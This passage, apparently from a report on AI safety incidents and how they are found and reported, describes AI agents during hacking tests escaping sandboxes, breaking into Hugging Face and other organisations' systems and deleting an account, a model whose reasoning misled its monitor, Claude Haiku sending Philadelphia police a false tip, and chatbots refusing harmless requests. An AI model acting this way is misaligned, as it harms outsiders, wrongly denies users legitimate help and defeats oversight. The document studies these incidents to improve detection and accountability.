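But the explanation leaves some doubt about the cause. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but Grok's training probably contributed, since the old instructions to sound blunt and match other people's tone would not make every model praise Hitler. xAI had also recently added a line to the published system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted that line on 8 July but later blamed the old instructions. Removing both the line and the old instructions would fix the problem whichever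 was responsible, but outsiders could not tell how much each had mattered.

A related fault appeared within days in Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI changed the system prompt again. Switching off the bot had stopped new posts, but the old ones had already spread across the internet and appeared in Grok 4's searches.

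### Quick repairs and retraining

Changing a system prompt is fast, cheap and easy to undo. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery overnight. Retraining can take weeks, and the new model needs to be tested again because it may have changed in other ways. During an incident, a quick repair is usually the right choice, as long as the developer keeps looking for the cause afterwards.

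Once a symptom is gone, people may stop looking for its cause. For example, Anthropic's workaround for the compiler bug that affected Claude hid the bug for eight months. After the Grok incident, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct the chatbot's politics through the system prompt, but that the underlying model had absorbed too much bad material. He expected the next model, trained on more carefully chosen data, to do better.

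Prompts and filters can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of them, and more with Meta's original safety prompt than without it. The prompt made the model react to the word "kill" instead of the question. Other side effects are harder to spot, such as the coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues found after adding a prompt against flattery.

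OpenAI openly accepts that some of its newer limits on violent content will also restrict legitimate users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Chen's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026) reports that users it believes are under 18 will get less information about weapons even if the question "appears harmless". A historian comparing two attacks will get a worse answer, and so will a 16-year-old who wants to know how to store the family's hunting rifle safely. But a blanket rule is harder to evade than one that depends on the user's stated reason, because an attacker can also claim to be a historian.

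OpenAI is also enabling ChatGPT to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and it may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures are milder than a ban, and a wrongly suspected user can come back. But the company has not committed to publishing how many chats it ends or how often its age predictions are wrong, so outsiders may not learn how many harmless users it has turned away.

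OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a slower repair that tries to avoid these mistakes by using more context. It explains that a question can look innocent until someone reads it alongside earlier messages. The company trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over a long conversation. It also had another model write short "safety summaries" of earlier chats, which ChatGPT receives only when there is a serious concern. If a user writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a classmate and asks on Thursday when the school's doors open, the summary could connect the two.

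In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 16% in cases of harm to others and by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it rose by 52% and 39%, respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 16% improvement could mean a rise from 80% to 93% or from 50% to 58%. At 58%, the safeguard would still be very unreliable. The tests also used simulated high-risk conversations, so the results may not carry over to real ones.

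The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary recorded the plot of a user's thriller as a real threat, ChatGPT might treat that person's later questions about chemistry or train times as suspicious. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but it is weak evidence about the novelists and worried parents whose conversations are most likely to trigger a false alarm. A better test would be to collect such conversations and count the needless refusals.

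Even retraining may not remove the cause. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without deleting its ability to give them. The old behaviour may return if someone finds an unusual way to ask. Developers therefore often keep a filter in place after retraining. This is sensible for severe harms, but it makes it harder to tell whether the retraining worked.

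The team can check whether retraining fixed the fault by testing the new model with the temporary repair switched off. In the dosing example, the emergency system prompt tells the chatbot to ask for the unit of weight. If the retrained model asks for it only while that instruction is present, the fault remains and will reappear if someone later removes the instruction.

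## Log reviews that found harms no user had reported

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The tests had no users who could have reported the break-ins. Anthropic found its cases by searching logs of what its models had written and done. The oldest case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

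### The disclosure that started the search

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway. AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, shared discoveries on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

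Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and blamed an autonomous system of AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. But the company did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so it could not have complained to the developer. OpenAI learned of the activity on 19 July from a security alert on its own systems, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

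OpenAI had missed much earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. In early July the agents caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the board. The security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new one. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, people inside the company had seen a warning sign, but the company did not respond correctly.

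OpenAI later ran its latest monitors over the old logs and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had been running such monitors on these tests. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

The review also found more people to notify. OpenAI (2026) updated its original disclosure to report that the models had used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

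### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. In six of them, about 1 in 23,500, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Claude attacked the same organisation in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

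All of these runs were tests, not work for a customer. Claude had to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional company's computers, in an environment built by an outside firm called Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have internet access, and neither company knew.

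Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

Before this, Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of its test transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. If the company had reviewed a random 10% of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

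1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The chance of including all three incidents would have been about 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six runs, Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of the total, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. Having software read everything makes more sense.

### The incident that the first search missed

The July count was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used AI agents to speed up the July search, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that the non-profit evaluator METR was preparing.

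Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but nothing else as severe.

This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show that the search has high recall. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Staff also knew about these four in advance and could make sure the search would catch them. Because the scan looked for signs of internet access, it could also have missed an agent that did damage without going online.

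### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's aims or behaviour. Claude had received false information about its environment, and in one test the fictional company shared its name with a real one. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed Claude's behaviour, and the September report examined that behaviour in detail.

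Anthropic identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm.

The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. To test whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

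That comparison is a little unfair to the original model. The copies had not been given the prompt saying there was no internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether the evidence was real, while the original had to question the evidence without being asked.

In another experiment, the researchers replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead with the plan about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It reliably dropped its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the target was on the live internet.

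Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. When the researchers replayed its decision, it acted against the company in about 69% of cases. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer instructions might have prevented the incident.

Bad test design also contributed to the January incident. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command did not work because Anthropic had set up the test incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

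Both explanations are partly right, because sealed test environments would have prevented all four incidents, but a more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that its targets were real. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute are further evidence that the model was partly at fault. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain what the model did there.

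How a company diagnoses an incident determines what it fixes. If Anthropic had kept to its July account, it might only have sealed its test environments. After the September analysis, it also added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness before each release. The company admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Any team that explains an incident by reading the model's reasoning could make the same mistake.

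In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database. By September, Anthropic had found that the model had also changed records and deleted a user's account. Companies that publish within a week of finding an incident should expect to issue corrections, but early publication is still worthwhile. Without OpenAI's preliminary disclosure in July, Anthropic might not have searched its own logs until much later.

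### New monitors and controls

Neither company had been monitoring these tests. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Anthropic had focused on the agents its own staff used, and wrote in August that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also isolated its riskiest tests more strongly and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

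Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow similar rules. They should check before every test that the environment is sealed, and watch each run in real time. They should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false, as it was in all four incidents, and the model may draw the wrong conclusions from it.

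Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't succeed by permitted means has more reason to try something else. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Severe alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing this kind of trigger in advance.

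A model can still mislead the AI monitor that checks its actions. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the logs of the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

In another of the incidents, which involved an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged the problem only when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The model had eventually written in its reasoning that it had broken into a real system and caused harm, and then it stopped. A developer should therefore run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning, even though this roughly doubles the cost.

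When Anthropic checked the tasks it uses in training, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on what it could reach. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

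In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not contain a description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

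Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and shut down the testing process responsible. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). In July, it had contacted the affected organisations within three days of identifying the incidents. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

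Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. If it had reached investigators, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned an innocent man who lived on that street.

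Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a drastic step, because an agent that browses the web for customers is harder to test realistically without live access. It is also the safest choice while the company can't be sure it would notice another false tip.

The tip also shows why it matters which harms a search result covers. Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no other case "of similar or worse severity". That may have been correct, since a false report to the police is less severe than breaking into a company's database. But the statement didn't cover milder harms, and a reader could easily have concluded from it that Claude had done nothing else wrong on real websites.

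### Why the tests matter for released products

The break-ins are weak evidence about what consumer products do, because the companies had told the models to attack something and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during such a test by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

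Models can overstep their limits without any instruction to hack. Anthropic simulated routine jobs in software and data engineering that Claude could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did, so the company seems to have made progress. Such attempts would be less common in practice because most real jobs can be finished, but customers do sometimes give an agent an impossible task, for example by forgetting to include a password.

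The police tip is the closest of these cases to ordinary use. Haiku 4.5 was filling in a web form, a task people want agents to do, and nobody had asked it to attack anything.

An agent that acts in the world can harm people who aren't its users. Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her a restaurant table for Saturday night. To be safe, the agent books five restaurants under slightly different names and cancels none of them. She enjoys her dinner and gives the agent a thumbs-up. The other four restaurants each lose a table's takings, and their owners have no feedback button. They probably don't suspect an AI, and even if they did, they couldn't tell whose it was. Hugging Face had the same difficulty, even with a security team and its own AI tools for investigating.

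### What log review can and cannot find

Log review can find harm to outsiders because it does not depend on anyone noticing and complaining. The table shows how long the developers took to discover each of the main incidents.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 to 20 July | By 21 July |
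| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery almost immediately, whereas Anthropic took between two and seven months to find the incidents in the last three rows. But most of that time passed before anyone looked for them. The July search found three incidents in about a day, so a developer that ran such searches continuously could remove most of the delay. OpenAI found its incident sooner because an automatic alert was already running on part of its systems.

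Logs usually record what an agent did but not how it affected other people. Anthropic could see that Claude had submitted the tip, but only the police could find out whether an investigator had read it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own side of the break-in. To assess the harm, a developer therefore has to contact the people affected, which takes time and may fail, as it initially did with the third organisation in July. A person who complains provides some of this information from the start.

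A log review also depends on what the company has kept. Anthropic could find an incident from January because it generally stores transcripts of its tests, and staff could read them in full because they contained no customers' private conversations. Consumer products have much stricter rules. If Google deletes an unrated Gemini chat after 72 hours, nobody can search it seven months later. AI judges can examine consumer conversations without showing them to staff, but only if the company has stored them, including every action the agent took.

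The hardest part of a log review is knowing what to search for. Anthropic looked for unexpected internet access because OpenAI had just disclosed a case of it. Anthropic had held the transcripts of two of the four incidents for months before July, but had no reason to run that search. A detective who received a strange tip could have phoned the company without first defining the problem.

Developers can reduce this dependence by searching for the conditions in which agents tend to misbehave. Anthropic's October report attributes most of its cases to Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Staff could therefore start by reviewing every run in which an agent failed repeatedly and then changed its approach. Such a search might have found the January incident, because that model had tried eight times to give up. It would probably have missed the police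 tip, since Haiku 4.5 completed its task without difficulty.

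## Incident registers, outside reports and legal duties

People harmed by an AI system often tell a journalist, a lawyer or their followers online, and may never tell its developer. Several organisations collect these accounts. Lawmakers have also begun to require developers to report some incidents.

### Registers built from the news

The best-known register is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of more than a thousand incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, usually by linking to a news article. Editors check the submissions and group those about the same event. The database includes near misses and deliberate misuse as well as errors by AI systems. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes it as capturing "emerging risks and especially significant issues".

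The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that relies more on automation. Software scans the world's news for stories about AI incidents and hazards (conditions that could lead to an incident) and groups the articles by event.

Nobody can tell from these registers how common a harm is or which chatbot is more dangerous. Suppose a register lists 40 incidents involving chatbot A, which has 500 million users, and 10 involving chatbot B, which has 50 million. A has four times as many incidents, but B has 2.5 times as many per user. Outsiders usually can't make this correction because they seldom know how much people use each product for a given purpose.

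Press coverage adds another error, because journalists prefer incidents that are dramatic, involve a famous company or have led to a lawsuit. If they cover one in ten of A's incidents but only one in fifty of B's, the true totals are 400 and 500. If a chatbot gives a thousand parents a slightly wrong dose for their child's medicine but no child becomes seriously ill, journalists probably won't cover it.

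Researchers can avoid relying on journalists by collecting users' own posts. Common Dreams describes a study of X posts in which people said that AI agents had deceived them or disobeyed commands. The researchers found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. This rise could have occurred without any agent becoming more deceptive, because more people may have been using agents by March, and users may have become quicker to recognise such behaviour and post about it.

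These collections are more useful for discovering kinds of harm. A single well-documented case shows that a harm can happen, and a developer can then write a test for it. However, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) points out that the databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. A news story about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide rarely gives the model's version or the full conversation, so an engineer may be unable to reproduce the fault.

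Wei and Heim think the databases need more support from industry and government. Most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society. By contrast, the main American database of dam failures receives material from federal programmes and dam engineers. Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and found that eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

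### The comparison with drug safety

Harm also goes unreported in medicine. Doctors can report a drug's suspected side effects to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with the side effects found by more thorough means, such as checking patients' records. In the median study, doctors and others had failed to report 94% of the side effects.

A regulator can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor, because the under-reporting rate varied too much. In the middle half of the studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%, so ten reports could mean about 56 side effects or about 500.

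Drug regulators often use a method that doesn't require the true total. They check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, using the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of the reaction for this drug, and b is the number of other reports for this drug. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other drugs.

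An AI register could use the same formula. If 30 of 200 reports about chatbot A concern self-harm, compared with 50 of 1,000 about other chatbots, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. That would justify an investigation, and investigators wouldn't need to know how many users A has. But if newspapers had just covered a self-harm case involving A, more people might report similar cases, and the ratio would rise even if A were no worse than its competitors. It would also rise if more of A's users were teenagers.

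The comparison with medicines fails in other ways. A drug's ingredients stay the same, whereas a developer can change a chatbot overnight and keep its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Reports from before and after an update may therefore concern quite different products. Patients often have a doctor who can recognise a side effect, while most chatbot users have to recognise harm themselves.

However, an AI developer may have stored the whole conversation, while a drug company can't watch what happens in a patient's body. The developer could run AI judges on a random sample of conversations, as described earlier, and check how many of the users in harmful ones had complained. This would give a rough estimate of under-reporting for harms that show up in the chat.

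### Standard reports for AI flaws

Researchers who find a fault before it harms anyone also need somewhere to report it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a 2025 proposal for a common reporting system by 34 authors, including Longpre and Appel. The main reason for a common system is that many flaws are "transferable", meaning that a technique that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

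Each report would name the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates, and include tags to help staff with triage. If the flaw is in what the model writes, the researcher should also say how often it occurs. In the earlier dosing example, a reviewer got the wrong dose in seven out of ten attempts. This shows the fault is real, but the true rate could be between about 35% and 93%, so more attempts would make the report more useful.

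A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and forward them to everyone who might need to act, such as model developers, companies that build apps on the models, and government agencies. The public would learn of a flaw after developers had time to fix it.

Researchers also need legal protection, because a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which testing can require. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that the researchers broke the company's testing rules. They also want researchers to be able to report anonymously. A company's promise would help, but it can't bind a prosecutor or another company.

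A delay before publication suits some flaws better than others. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks, but classes most of the problems it finds as behavioural. The distinction makes sense because publishing a jailbreak helps attackers, while reporting that a chatbot flatters people mostly helps its users.

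### A public reporting website

On 1 July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs people with such material to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

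The form then shows up to 30 fields, of which the reporter has to fill in only six. The website suggests suitable recipients, and the reporter can download the report or choose where to send it. If the mother in the dosing example used it, her report could also reach other companies whose chatbots assume kilograms.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to design the form in *FLARE-AI*. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most systems asked for the model's name but had no standard way to record its version or how the person had accessed it. Developers told the researchers they need these details, which would have been useful during the Claude faults of 2025, when the routing error had almost no effect on customers using Google's cloud.

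So far there is little evidence that FLARE-AI brings in useful reports. Security researchers tried early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. These trials showed that experts can complete the form, but did not test whether ordinary users would find it, which is harder to achieve. The team does not appear to have published usage figures. At launch, the website could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

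In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, a WIRED article by Knight (2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, warned of a flood of minor reports. She also said that reporting schemes need the backing of credible organisations. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 could provide some of that backing. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop reporting standards and run a central database of AI flaws.

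### What the law requires

Developers can ignore a report from FLARE-AI, but some laws require them to report incidents to the government. The table shows the main European and American rules as of 5 December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where it happened | Formally applies, but the rules defining high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
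| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving a signatory's model | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The same as for Article 55 | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police for imminent risks | In force since January 2026 |
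| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or an authority such as the police for imminent risks | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants. Under Article 72, providers of these systems must also run post-market monitoring, systematically collecting data on how a product performs after release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed when the definition of a high-risk system and the main requirements take effect. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

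Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list the chapter on monitoring and incident reporting among the postponed provisions, so that chapter has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply.

Article 55 matters more for the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Signatories promise to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report them. After the first report, they update the authorities every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. Anthropic, OpenAI,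 Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with Article 55.

California and New York use a narrower trigger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the four events that count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes death or injury
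- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

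New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that such an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this deadline is one of the main differences from California's law. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, but must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Few users could know whether a fault shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so most useful reports will probably come from developers and their employees. In September 2026, New York's attorney general opened a portal where AI workers can confidentially report unsafe conduct (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*).

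In both states, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its models' break-ins, and a developer in that position would not miss either deadline. A company that never searches its logs therefore has nothing to report. The European rules are better in this respect because they also require companies to look for incidents.

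Since August 2023, China has required AI services to offer users a way to report problems. Their providers must also report illegal content to the government, so the system serves censorship as well as safety.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary but covers feedback more broadly. It advises organisations to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against a system's outcomes, and to use what they learn when evaluating the system. Affected communities include people who have never used the product, such as the job applicant in the earlier example about a false criminal record. The appeals that chatbot companies offer are mostly against bans. For the applicant, an appeal would mean disputing the chatbot's answer and having somebody check that the chatbot had stopped repeating it.

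### What companies report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, assessed leading developers in 2025 and found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI did tell the institute that it had ways to repair faults, including response plans, on-call staff and the ability to roll back a model worldwide, which it had used for GPT-4o.

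The 2026 assessment covers evidence up to 3 June. It shows some progress:

| Company | What the institute found on telling governments about incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A procedure for identifying incidents, assembling a response team and reporting within legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | An aim to share information if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
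| Meta | Summaries of risks from internal use, where appropriate |
| xAI and Mistral | Nothing found |

OpenAI's entry comes from its own answer to the institute's survey. The answer is surprising because California's law had applied since January and OpenAI had signed the European code. The law binds the company regardless of its internal policy, but staff who discover an incident outside working hours are more likely to meet a deadline if someone has written down whom to call.

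Anthropic published its framework after California and the EU introduced their rules, and describes it as a response to them. This suggests that the laws have had some effect, at least on written policy. The institute relies mainly on public documents and can't verify the companies' claims, so its results measure what companies have written more than how they behave in an incident.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026 the forum said that its members had successfully shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared. The agreement mainly concerns national security and public safety, so it probably would not cover a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

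OpenAI became more open after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). This goes well beyond its survey answer. But OpenAI still decides what to include, and if it reports fewer incidents next year, readers won't know whether its models have improved or its publication standards have changed.

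### Arguments over mandatory reporting

The best argument for mandatory reports is that one company's disclosure can reveal another's incident, as OpenAI's did when it led Anthropic to search its logs. When reporting is voluntary, a company has good reasons to stay silent, since it bears the embarrassment while competitors and the public get most of the benefit.

Cost is a weak objection to the current state laws because they apply only to developers of frontier models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Writing a report is a small expense for a company that can pay for that much training. Cost would matter more if lawmakers extended the duties to a firm like Nomi, the companion service with seven employees. Short deadlines mean that early reports will contain errors, as Anthropic's first account of its break-ins did. The European code handles this sensibly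 by asking for a quick first report and regular updates.

Over-reporting is a more serious problem. If a law penalizes companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much, a cautious legal department will report everything. If ten services each confirmed self-harm reports at Character.AI's rate of about seven a day and had to send them all to a regulator, the regulator would receive about 70 a day on that subject alone. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version of New York's law would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the law closer to California's.

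Companies also worry about confidentiality. An incident report may describe an unrepaired security flaw, a trade secret or a user's private conversation. California exempts these reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. That protects companies and users, but it may leave outside researchers with too little information to check whether other models have the same fault.

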